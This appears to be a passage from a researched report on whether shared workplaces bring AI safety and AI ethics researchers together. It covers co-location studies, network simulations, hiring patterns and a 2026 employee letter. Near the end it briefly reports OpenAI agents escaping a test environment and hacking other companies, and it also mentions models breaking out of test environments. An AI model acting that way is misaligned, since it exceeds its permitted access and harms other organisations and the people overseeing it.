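Catalini divided the pairs of labs by how much their keywords or references overlapped before the moves. Sharing a building raised the chance of a joint paper by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points for dissimilar labs. The increase for similar labs was at most 0.6 points and not statistically significant. He argues that similar labs already meet at conferences and read the same journals, while dissimilar ones may not know what they could do together until they share a building.

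That would be good news for a workplace with both safety and ethics researchers, but the evidence is thin. The effect for dissimilar labs is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use. The estimate for similar labs is so uncertain that the true effect could be as large as the one for dissimilar labs.

At Harvard, by contrast, being in the same room raised the rate of joint applications from 0.35% to 0.94% among pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology. Boudreau and colleagues detected no effect for pairs from different areas. The meetings also did not help imaging specialists and clinicians find each other more than they helped other pairs, although progress in imaging needs both kinds of expertise.

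In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed the Harvard participants' publications for six years and used data from electronic badges that recorded who had interacted at the events. Among pairs who had met, those with some common interests wrote 1.2 more papers together, while those in the same field wrote about one fewer. So few pairs applied for a grant together that 1.2 can hardly be an average for all pairs who had met and shared some interests, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size. Pairs from the same field who had met also cited each other less, which Lane and colleagues interpret as a sign of competition.

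The Paris and Harvard results may differ because the researchers had different amounts of time together. Two neurologists can recognise in 90 minutes a project that both had already partly imagined, but two labs with different vocabularies may need years in the same building. If so, a two-day workshop like the one at Stanford would start fewer projects between safety and ethics researchers than a shared floor would. The topic would matter too. Ana and Joseph have plenty to discuss if both study how Calder trains its chatbot on human feedback. An expert on robustness to distorted images would have much less to discuss with an expert on software that manages warehouse workers.

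### Do neighbours come to study the same things?

Labs at Jussieu also influenced what their neighbours cited. Catalini compared the references in each lab's papers, excluding joint papers because they would make co-authors look alike. Five or more years after becoming neighbours, labs were 20% more similar in what they cited. The overlap began to grow about two years after the move. Ana might therefore start to cite fairness research in her own papers even if she never wrote one with Joseph, though she could do so without taking up that field's questions.

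Labs that the moves separated cited increasingly different work, but there was no clear drop in how often they collaborated. Apparently, people who already know each other can keep collaborating at a distance but stop picking up each other's ideas. The same may be true of remote work. Two researchers who have already written a paper together could probably write the next one from home, whereas two new employees who have never met might not think of working together. Jussieu is a mild test of the effects of distance, because no two labs were more than about 450 metres apart.

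The two-year delay is awkward for AI companies, which may reorganise again before they see the benefits. If the Anthropic Institute, which dates from March 2026, followed the Paris timetable, it would not produce many new joint papers before 2028. It might produce them sooner, because AI researchers publish faster than most scientists.

### Why less contact might be better

Researchers who sit near each other and read the same papers may also make the same mistake. Using computer simulations, Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that a group of scientists is sometimes more likely to reach the right conclusion when its members know less about each other's results.

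In a simplified version, three researchers, Ana, Joseph and Mei, want to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers. They know that the old training method works in 50% of difficult cases. A new method works in 60%, but they know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%.

1. Each researcher starts with an estimate of the probability that the new method is better: 60% for Ana, 70% for Joseph and 80% for Mei.
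2. Each tries whichever method looks better to them on ten cases.
3. They exchange results with the people they are in contact with and revise their estimates. Each success of the new method multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5.
4. They choose a method again and repeat the process.

In the first round, all three try the new method and are unlucky. Ana has three successes, and Joseph and Mei have five each, making 13 successes and 17 failures. If they all see each other's results, all three estimates fall below 50% and they return to the old method. They already know how well that works, so they learn nothing more about the new one and stay wrong forever. Luck bad enough to make all three give up in the first round happens about one time in 20.

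Now suppose Ana talks to Joseph and Joseph talks to Mei, but Ana and Mei have no contact. Mei never sees Ana's bad results, so she carries on. From the second round on, the new method succeeds in six out of ten cases whenever somebody tries it.

| Estimated probability that the new method is better | Ana | Joseph | Mei |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone in contact, after round 1 | 23% | 32% | 44% |
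| Ana and Mei not in contact, after round 1 | 23% | 32% | 80% |
| After round 2 | 23% | 51% | 90% |
| After round 3 | 40% | 84% | 98% |
| After round 4 | 60% | 96% | Over 99% |

Joseph returns to the new method after the second round because of Mei's results, and Ana returns after the fourth because of his. But some contact is essential. If Ana had worked alone, she would have given up after her three successes and never learned that she was wrong.

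Less contact also makes the group slower. If each of the three had succeeded in six of ten cases in the first round, Ana's estimate would have risen to 94% with full contact, but only to 88% without Mei's results. Zollman found this trade-off between speed and reliability throughout his simulations.

However, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) found in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* that the benefit of less contact often disappeared when they changed the model's settings. Less contact helps only when the problem is hard, because there are few researchers, little data or two methods that perform almost equally well. In the example, if each person tried the new method on 100 cases instead of ten, the chance that all three would give up after one round would fall from about one in 20 to less than one in 5,000. In their preprint, they called reducing contact "a robustly poor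 recommendation", but the phrase is not in the published abstract.

Social pressure might strengthen the case for some distance. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023) analyses a model in which scientists prefer, all else being equal, to do what their neighbours do. In the example, Mei rescues the group by continuing after both colleagues have stopped. If she disliked being the odd one out, she might stop too, and nobody would produce the evidence the others needed.

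### What applies to safety and ethics researchers

Proximity probably also helps safety and ethics researchers, who seldom write papers together, discover partners. This effect may be weaker at a company than at a university, because managers often decide who is on a team, whereas scientists at Jussieu and Harvard could mostly choose whom to work with. Ana may learn on the first day that Joseph would be an ideal partner and still need the vice-president's permission to start. For Calder, sharing a project is therefore likely to matter more than sitting on the same corridor, which fits what Allen and colleagues found among engineers.

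Zollman's argument is relevant when both communities want the answer to the same factual question. Ana and Joseph might disagree about which of two tests better predicts harmful answers, and more data could settle it. They would do well to try the tests separately before comparing results, so that one unlucky trial does not lead both of them to give up on a good test. But Calder cannot learn from any number of trials how much discrimination to accept in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. The researchers in Zollman's example all want the same thing, while safety and ethics researchers often differ in their values. *Networks and Values* (Korf and O'Connor, 2024) discusses how values can affect whole scientific communities in unexpected ways, and a model based only on success rates leaves out these effects.

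Bringing the two communities together does not always help, even on factual questions. Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, found that more contact between people who disagree can help them reach both agreement and the truth, but does not always do so. The problem now is probably too little contact, though. Zollman (2010) showed that strong initial beliefs can stop a group from abandoning a good idea too early, but when he combined strong beliefs with limited contact, his simulated scientists kept disagreeing and never settled on the better theory. Many safety and ethics researchers have strong beliefs about AI's dangers, and few of their papers engage with the other field.

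## Does a shared workplace change who is hired?

Employers with both safety and ethics researchers have recently sought people from psychology, law, economics and philosophy as well as computer science, but there is no good evidence that sharing a workplace caused this. Their job advertisements suggest that they prefer social scientists who can code and who already take AI safety seriously. No such employer appears to publish the gender or ethnicity of the people on teams that combine safety and ethics researchers.

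### Discipline and demographics

A team can broaden its disciplines without changing demographically, or vice versa. Suppose Calder's last 20 research hires included six women and two social scientists. If the next 20 include six women and eight social scientists, Calder has gained new expertise but still hires the same share of women. If they include twelve women and two social scientists, the share of women has doubled but the share of social scientists hasn't changed. Joseph's work could benefit from either change. A linguist would know how to study dialect, and a colleague who grew up speaking one might notice errors the linguist misses.

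The available demographic figures cover whole companies or government departments. Women made up 33.8% of Google's US employees in its 2024 report, up from 29.0% in 2014, and Black workers made up 5.7%, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025). Google and Microsoft did not publish 2025 reports. In Britain, employers with at least 250 staff must publish the gap between men's and women's average pay, according to Google's *UK Binary Gender Pay Gap Report 2025-26*, but a research team is far too small for the rule to apply to it separately. The AI Security Institute's parent department was 51.8% women in March 2025, according to DSIT's *Gender pay gap report, 2025* (2025), but most of the department's staff do not work on testing AI models.

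Company-wide hiring data is also becoming scarcer. As You Sow's *Workplace Equity Report* found that 215 companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, disclosed hiring rates by gender in 2026, down from 267 a year earlier.

Employers probably have more demographic data than they publish. Anthropic invites applicants to give their demographic details and keeps the answers confidential, and the AI Security Institute uses an anonymous form to monitor its selection process. They have a good reason not to publish the results for small teams. When Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had nine members, for example, a table of their ethnicities might have identified individuals. Outsiders can't replace this data by guessing from names and photographs, because they would get some people wrong and couldn't tell which.

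### Who has joined so far

Anthropic named three founding hires when it announced its Institute in March 2026. Matt Botvinick, a former professor of neural computation at Princeton, came from a fellowship at Yale Law School to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia, took leave to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig joined to connect the company's economic research with model training.

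The three hires, a neuroscientist working on law and two people working on economics, are an unusual group for an AI company. But Botvinick and Hitzig had already worked at other leading AI companies, and Anthropic mentions no background in fairness or discrimination for any of the three. Anthropic announced the hires on the same day as the merger, so they can't be a result of its researchers working together in the Institute. At most, the plan for the Institute helped attract them.

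A merger can also make a workplace look more interdisciplinary without any hiring. If ten engineers and ten economists who already work for the same company move into one unit, half of the unit will be economists, but the company will employ the same people as before.

Staff pages do little to show whether a shared workplace changes who is hired. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity combines the arts, humanities and social sciences with the natural, medical and technical sciences, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* page. But only six of the 27 people on the institute's *Academic staff* page have job titles that name a field: history, social science, law and AI, ethical design, natural language processing, and trustworthy AI. Most of the rest have titles such as "research fellow" or "assistant research professor".

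Some researchers describe their training in interviews. In the CSER interview *SJ Beard, Academic Programme Manager and Senior Research Associate*, Beard mentions a philosophy doctorate on people's responsibilities to future generations and experience in British politics. But a count based on such interviews would leave out everyone who hasn't given one. In March 2025, the British AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* page gave six leaders' names and roles but not their disciplines. Anthropic's Societal Impacts page named no staff in November 2026.

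### What employers ask for

A job advertisement shows which applicants would be ruled out, though not who was hired. Most of these advertisements prioritise technical skills. For an engineering post in Societal Impacts in June 2026, the AI Security Institute required Python and a knowledge of machine learning but listed a specialisation in social science only as desirable, which is reasonable for an engineer.

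The institute's Human Influence team is a better test, because it studies people. For a research assistant post that closed the same month, the AI Security Institute welcomed psychologists and cognitive scientists but required strong coding skills, advanced statistics and experience of experiments on people. A psychologist who runs online trials could easily qualify, but a sociologist who had spent a year watching how job centre staff use an AI system probably couldn't. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it also advertised for a *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research*, a post that combined training in behavioural science with experience of machine learning research.

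Google DeepMind has advertised jobs whose titles combine the two fields, but the entry requirements differed. The *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety and Fairness* job was open only to people with a doctorate in computer science, machine learning or a related technical field. The *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher* job was also open to people with a doctorate in social science or public policy, and applicants needed proven expertise in AI ethics, AI policy or a similar field.

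Anthropic has advertised for a *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* at least twice, which allows a rough comparison over time. In April 2024, it wanted someone comfortable setting their own research agenda, and gave testing a model's fairness as an example of the work. In early 2026, it wanted someone who could take direction and did not need to pursue "a predetermined research agenda". Previous research on societal impacts had become "a plus but not required", and fairness was no longer among the examples. Anthropic wanted technical experience both times.

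The newer job may give a researcher more influence over Claude, because it involves working with the people who fine-tune the model and turning findings into improvements. But it offers less freedom to pursue awkward questions of one's own. The second advertisement appeared around the time of the merger, so the change probably has more to do with the team's growth and its closer links to model training than with the Institute.

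### How mixing could widen or narrow recruitment

A mixed workplace can create jobs that did not exist before. When Anthropic advertised for analysts at the Institute in spring 2026, it asked for at least seven years of policy or applied research and said that applicants didn't need to be machine learning researchers. Google DeepMind's *Senior Psychologist or Sociologist, AI Psychology Safety* was for people who knew about subjects such as child development and attachment. (Despite the title, the listed doctorates were in psychology, human-computer interaction and cognitive science, so a sociologist had to hope that theirs counted as a "related field".)

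People in such jobs may still have lower status than their technical colleagues. The highest salary for the Institute's analysts was $345,000, slightly less than the $350,000 minimum for the research scientist in Societal Impacts. Both are far more than a sociology department would typically pay, so pay alone is unlikely to deter applicants.

Referrals can preserve a workplace's balance of safety and ethics researchers or shift it. If each of Calder's 36 safety researchers and 9 ethics researchers recommends one person from their own community, 20% of the recommendations will be for ethics researchers, the same as their share of the staff. If a third of each group instead recommends someone from the other community, 27 recommendations will be for safety researchers and 18 for ethics researchers, so the ethics share doubles to 40%. Friendships between the communities therefore raise the smaller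 one's share of recommendations. But Ana can recommend only ethics researchers she knows, and they are likely to be the ones who get on with safety researchers.

A hiring panel can narrow recruitment by valuing only one kind of evidence. A panel of four engineers, for example, may be unable to tell a careful interview study from a careless one, and so choose the candidate whose code they can check. A panel member who knows interview research can explain the difference. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees feared that her colleagues would look down on human studies as "woman" research. A panel that did so could also hire fewer women, without ever discussing gender.

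An employer can recruit from many disciplines every year and still have a narrow team if the same kinds of people keep leaving. Some are laid off, as ethics staff at Microsoft and Meta were, and others resign because nobody uses their work.

### Schneider's model

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider combined attraction, selection and attrition in a single model in 1987. Jackson and Chung (2008) explain in *The People Make the Place Complicated* that Schneider thought an organisation's behaviour depends fundamentally on the attributes of its people. In his model, an organisation attracts people who resemble its staff, selects the most similar of them, and loses those who turn out not to fit, so its members become more alike over time.

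Suppose Calder is recruiting for its mixed team from 200 qualified people. Half are technical researchers, who work mainly with code and experiments, and half are fieldworkers, who rely on interviews and observation.

| Stage | Technical researchers | Fieldworkers | Fieldworkers' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified for the job | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Apply (attraction) | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Join Calder (selection) | 10 | 4 | 29% |
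| Still there after two years (attrition) | 9 | 2 | 18% |

The panel is only slightly biased, hiring one in four technical applicants and one in five fieldworkers. If it had hired both at the same rate, Calder would have hired one more fieldworker, who would have had an even chance of leaving within two years. Calder would therefore gain more by finding out why half of its fieldworkers leave, or why so few apply.

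In the next round, fieldworkers see a team of nine technical researchers and two fieldworkers, and ten apply instead of 20. At the same hiring and retention rates, Calder hires two of them and keeps one. If it also keeps nine more technical researchers and nobody else leaves, the team has 18 technical researchers and three fieldworkers, so fieldworkers make up 14% of it.

The cycle could also work in the other direction. If a merger gave the team five experienced fieldworkers from the start, more fieldworkers might apply, and those who joined would have colleagues who understood their work. The first members of a new unit therefore have a disproportionate influence, which makes the Anthropic Institute's three founding hires worth examining.

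The evidence for the attraction step is weaker than it appears in the table. *Do People Make the Place?* describes a test in which people chose between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need the researchers measured. Schneider was also writing mainly about psychological characteristics, so applying his model to academic disciplines extends it. A computer scientist and an anthropologist might have very similar personalities and both fit in well at Calder.

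### Are the critics still outside?

Putting AI safety and AI ethics researchers in one workplace could bring in people from new disciplines but few new opinions. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026) was open to people with doctorates in sociology, philosophy, law and several other subjects who also had two years' experience of AI research. Google DeepMind preferred applicants interested in AI safety, and the job was to study what happens after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. A sociologist who regards AGI as a marketing slogan would have to base their work on a premise they reject.

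Anthropic's application process may have a similar effect. Anthropic introduced the Institute with a prediction that extremely powerful AI will arrive far sooner than many people think. Anthropic also asks applicants why they want to work there, suggests an answer of 200 to 400 words, and says it values this answer highly. Someone who, like Emily Bender, rejects an alliance with people focused on existential risk would find that answer hard to write.

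Employers can reasonably expect staff to believe in a project's purpose, and many critics would refuse to work for an AI company anyway. This limits the range of views that a shared workplace brings together. Calder might hire a sociologist who agrees with Ana that catastrophe is the most urgent problem. It would learn a lot about how people respond to its chatbot, but might still have nobody who asks whether schools should use it at all.

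Researchers could use public information to partly test whether mixed workplaces hire ethics researchers who are already sympathetic to AI safety. They could take the ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging or confrontational and look up where the authors worked in the following years. If mixed workplaces recruited many of the bridging authors and none of the confrontational ones, that would suggest they do. It would not show whether the confrontational authors had been turned down or had never applied.

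### The figures that would show a real change

A researcher could study a merger much as Catalini studied the moves at Jussieu, by comparing how hiring changed in the merged teams with how it changed at a similar employer that kept its teams separate. The researcher should count only people who join from outside the company, because internal transfers change a team without changing whom the company hires.

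Suppose the share of Calder's research hires with a record in ethics research rose from 15% (three of 20) in the two years before its merger to 40% (eight of 20) in the two years after. Suppose also that the share at a comparable company with separate teams rose from 20% to 30% over the same period. The merger might then account for 15 of the 25 percentage points in Calder's increase, or three hires. A difference that small could easily be chance, so a researcher would have to combine data from several mergers.

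The figures should also cover each stage of Schneider's model: who applied, who received an offer, who accepted it and who was still there two years later. In *Some Differences Make a Difference*, Jackson, Brett and colleagues studied other workplaces, measuring how much individuals differed from the rest of their group, and how varied each group was, in characteristics such as age, education and length of service. They then related these differences to recruitment, promotion and turnover. At Calder, the same approach could show whether Joseph's colleagues leave because they are ethics researchers or because they are new.

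An independent body could collect confidential figures on gender and ethnicity from several employers and publish only the combined results, so that nobody could identify the members of a nine-person team. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute already ask applicants for some of this information. But applicants can decline to answer, and if many do, even the combined figures could be misleading.

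## Does working together reduce hostility?

There is no good evidence that working together makes AI safety and AI ethics researchers less hostile to each other. Nobody seems to have measured researchers' opinions of the other community before and after they joined a shared workplace. Company staff with backgrounds in both fields signed the same public letter in 2026, but that has several plausible explanations besides working together.

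### The quarrels of 2022 and 2023

In the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) argued that ethics and alignment teams often worked on similar problems. Yet the two camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other", according to the extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022). Many alignment researchers saw ethics work at the top AI companies as little more than public relations.

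Piper also quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who admitted that some people working on long-term AI policy ignored or minimised immediate harms. He said this more than three years before Anthropic created the Institute he now leads, so working there can't have caused his sympathy for the other side.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson became more aware of the hostility when he took a year's leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. Häggström (2024) recounts a November 2022 talk in which Aaronson said he had until recently thought that "AI safety" and "AI ethics" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". First-person accounts like this are rare.

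The hostility became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Bristow and colleagues. Three days after the letter appeared, a reply was published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded after losing her job at Google. The writers agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but accused its backers of "fearmongering and AI hype". They listed three current problems that the letter left out: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

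Part of this was ordinary disagreement about which harms matter most. But DAIR also called longtermism a dangerous ideology, which criticizes people's motives as well as their evidence. The Future of Life Institute had cited ethics research in its notes, including a 2021 paper on language models by Laura Weidinger and others, but this evidently did not persuade ethics researchers that anyone had listened to them.

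### How they speak of each other now

Research papers are mostly calm in tone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted fewer than 1% of the papers they classified as confrontational. That figure pools several years, so we can't tell from it whether researchers have become more polite since 2023. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe critics who still attribute malign intent to the founders of AI safety, and others who still dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers".

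Bo and colleagues heard milder complaints in their 2026 interviews, but the angriest people on either side are unlikely to have agreed to take part.

Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár wrote one of the most detailed recent arguments for cooperation, and Kasirzadeh comes from a shared workplace, with positions at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. But their paper is about shared research problems. They leave it to anthropologists and sociologists to study whether the communities themselves can be reconciled, which would require spending time with them.

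The best-known public disputes inside AI companies have been between researchers and managers, not between safety and ethics researchers. Jan Leike's complaint was about OpenAI's priorities, and Time reported that Gebru's dispute with Google reached a crisis when she refused to take her name off a paper. This may be because safety and ethics colleagues get on well, but it may also be because they seldom meet or because they keep their quarrels private.

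### The 2026 employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", the best available test of whether staff from both communities will take the same public position. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause.

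The letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, contains nothing about discrimination, privacy, working conditions or any other specific present harm. The main danger it describes is that AI development may accelerate until people can no longer understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need time to "address emerging risks", improve security and strengthen oversight.

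The phrase "emerging risks" is vague. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that the public would think of current problems such as models breaking out of test environments, while signers could mean the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous, but defends it because it allowed more people to sign. A fairness researcher could also read her own concerns into it. This is close to the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas proposed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers' comments confirm their reasons differed. One Google researcher thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

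Some people with a background in ethics or social research did sign. A copy of the list made on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among the signers were Weidinger, who led Google DeepMind's work on sociotechnical evaluation; Piotr Mirowski, whose job title at Google includes "AI and Society"; and Dee Cattle, a Google research strategist for "Ethics & Safety". Anthropic's signers included Clark, Marina Favaro of the Anthropic Institute, and Miles McCain, who built the Clio tool.

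A few signatures from social researchers are roughly what one would expect even if they were no keener on the letter than their colleagues. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening. At that rate, about three of the roughly 30 people the Institute began with would have signed. Most signers didn't name their team, so a proper comparison is impossible.

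The 70 public comments are mainly about the speed of progress, competition and loss of control. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta is apparently the only commenter who named discrimination, which he placed on the same spectrum of risks as privacy violations, biological weapons and loss of human control. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed risks to safety, jobs, democracy and the environment, and asked for binding regulation. Weidinger wrote that a race without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest would prevent society from deciding deliberately how to introduce AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many plans for a slowdown would concentrate power, one of the problems DAIR had raised in 2023.

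These comments show that a person can care about both kinds of harm and sign a letter about only one, but not that anyone has become less hostile. Weidinger had worked on ethics and safety for years, and there is no record of what the other signers thought of the opposite community before they shared an employer with it.

### Other explanations for a thaw

If relations have improved, a common opponent may be part of the reason. The American government removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the same research agreement in 2025, so both communities lost official support. Political pressure has also united people at different companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a 2026 appeal for limits on military AI. The signers accused officials of trying to divide the companies and wrote that they wanted to create "shared understanding and solidarity".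 Military AI is also closer than automated AI research to what ethics researchers usually study.

Rapid progress is a better explanation for the July letter. A week before it appeared, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One commenter from Meta called the incident an undeniable warning, though it can't explain the whole effort, because collecting more than 1,100 signatures probably took longer than a week. The incident also made an old distinction less useful, since an ethics researcher doesn't need to believe in superintelligence to object when a company's software breaks into another company's computers. If rapid progress brought the two communities together, researchers at universities that employ only one of them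 should have changed their minds as well.

A workplace can also become calmer because its fiercest critics leave. Google may have had fewer internal arguments after Gebru and several of her colleagues left, but the hostility continued outside the company. In 2023, her new institute published one of the sharpest attacks on the pause letter. A survey of only Google's remaining staff would have shown an improvement while the public dispute was getting worse.

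The people who stay may be careful about what they say in public. Nearly a quarter of the letter's first-day signers (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, although Mowshowitz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Even more people would presumably want anonymity when criticising a colleague's department. The caution extends beyond companies. In a paper pleading for reconciliation, Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, and did not name the people who had commented on their draft because the topic was so sensitive.

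### Agreement or silence?

Public criticism is a poor measure of hostility. Suppose Joseph published six posts attacking safety research in the year before Calder's reorganisation and none in the year after. He may have come to respect Ana's field, or he may have stopped because a new vice-president reads his posts.

| What to look at | If Joseph respects Ana's field | If he is only keeping quiet |
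| --- | --- | --- |
| His answers to an anonymous survey | He rates safety researchers' competence and honesty higher than before | His ratings are as low as before |
| Project meetings | He disagrees openly about particular results | He says little, or complains afterwards |
| His reviews of papers by strangers | He judges safety papers on their merits | He still dismisses them |
| What he writes if he leaves Calder | His criticism stays moderate | The attacks resume |

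None of these signs is reliable alone. Joseph might doubt that a survey of nine ethics researchers is anonymous, and people who leave a company are often angry about something else. Open disagreement in meetings can be encouraging, because people rarely argue in detail with colleagues they consider incompetent or dishonest.

Researchers who say nothing about the other team may privately feel goodwill or hostility toward it. Bristow and colleagues warn of "pluralistic ignorance", in which people keep quiet because each thinks nobody else in their community agrees with them. About half of Calder's ethics researchers might privately think that Ana's team does excellent work, while each believes the other eight would be appalled to hear it. One person speaking up could then change the atmosphere quickly without changing anybody's opinion.

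### Do companies absorb their critics?

Even a real drop in hostility could be bad for the public if companies achieved it by hiring their critics. An ethics researcher who joins an AI company depends on it for her salary, her data and permission to publish. She may drop the questions that would annoy her managers most. Her reputation also makes the company's safety work look broader than it is. For example, people who recognise Weidinger's name on the 2026 letter might assume that the letter deals with the social harms she has studied.

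Google's treatment of two papers illustrates how it could take credit for its ethics researchers' useful work without accepting their criticism. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell helped write both the paper that introduced model cards, which people now compare to nutrition labels on food, and a later one that criticised large language models. Google published a prominent blog post about model cards. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) reports finding no similar post about the critical paper, which was at the centre of Gebru's departure.

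Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a related danger, in which people invoke the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities. Alignment researchers made much the same accusation in 2022 when they dismissed company ethics work as public relations, so both communities have reason to worry that their concerns will be used this way.

The best reply is that insiders can learn and change things that outsiders can't. For example, Anthropic's disempowerment study depended on private conversations, and Clio changed how the company monitors safety. Researchers inside Google also helped make model cards a widely accepted practice.

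But model cards and Clio help a company do what it already wants. The critical paper questioned whether companies should keep building larger language models, which a company that sells them will always find harder to accept. The disempowerment study falls in between, because it was embarrassing but the researchers did not conclude that Anthropic should withdraw Claude. Ethics staff would face a tougher test if their findings required their employer to withdraw a product. Until they have passed that test, outside critics like DAIR remain necessary, even if they make relations between the communities less friendly.

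### Proposals for ending the split

Bristow and colleagues propose five ways to overcome the dichotomy. The first is to build institutions that cover every concern, with different teams responsible for different problems. That could settle arguments over who works on what, but it could also leave Ana and Joseph sharing only an employer.

Their second proposal, broad collaborations, has a better record. They cite open letters that called for including general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, restricting deepfakes made without people's consent, and giving independent evaluators a legal safe harbour. Unlike a general statement about risk, these letters contained specific demands, and people could sign them without sharing a workplace.

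The third is to test disputed claims, if possible through "adversarial collaborations", in which opponents work together to identify assumptions that evidence could settle. Ana and Joseph could agree in advance on what would show that work on catastrophic risks takes money from work on discrimination, and then examine Calder's budgets. They might not like each other more afterwards, but they would have a figure to discuss instead of an accusation.

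Fourth, they want more "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or criticise their own, as Clark did in 2022. Finally, they propose giving the public a say, for example through citizens' assemblies, so that neither community decides on everyone's behalf.

Some people oppose any attempt to bridge the divide. Bristow and colleagues believe that these people are a minority, and that most researchers would support bridging it in return for reasonable concessions. For example, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real. Ana could acknowledge this without lowering her estimate of the risk. In return, Joseph could acknowledge that a danger may be real even if companies profit from talking about it.
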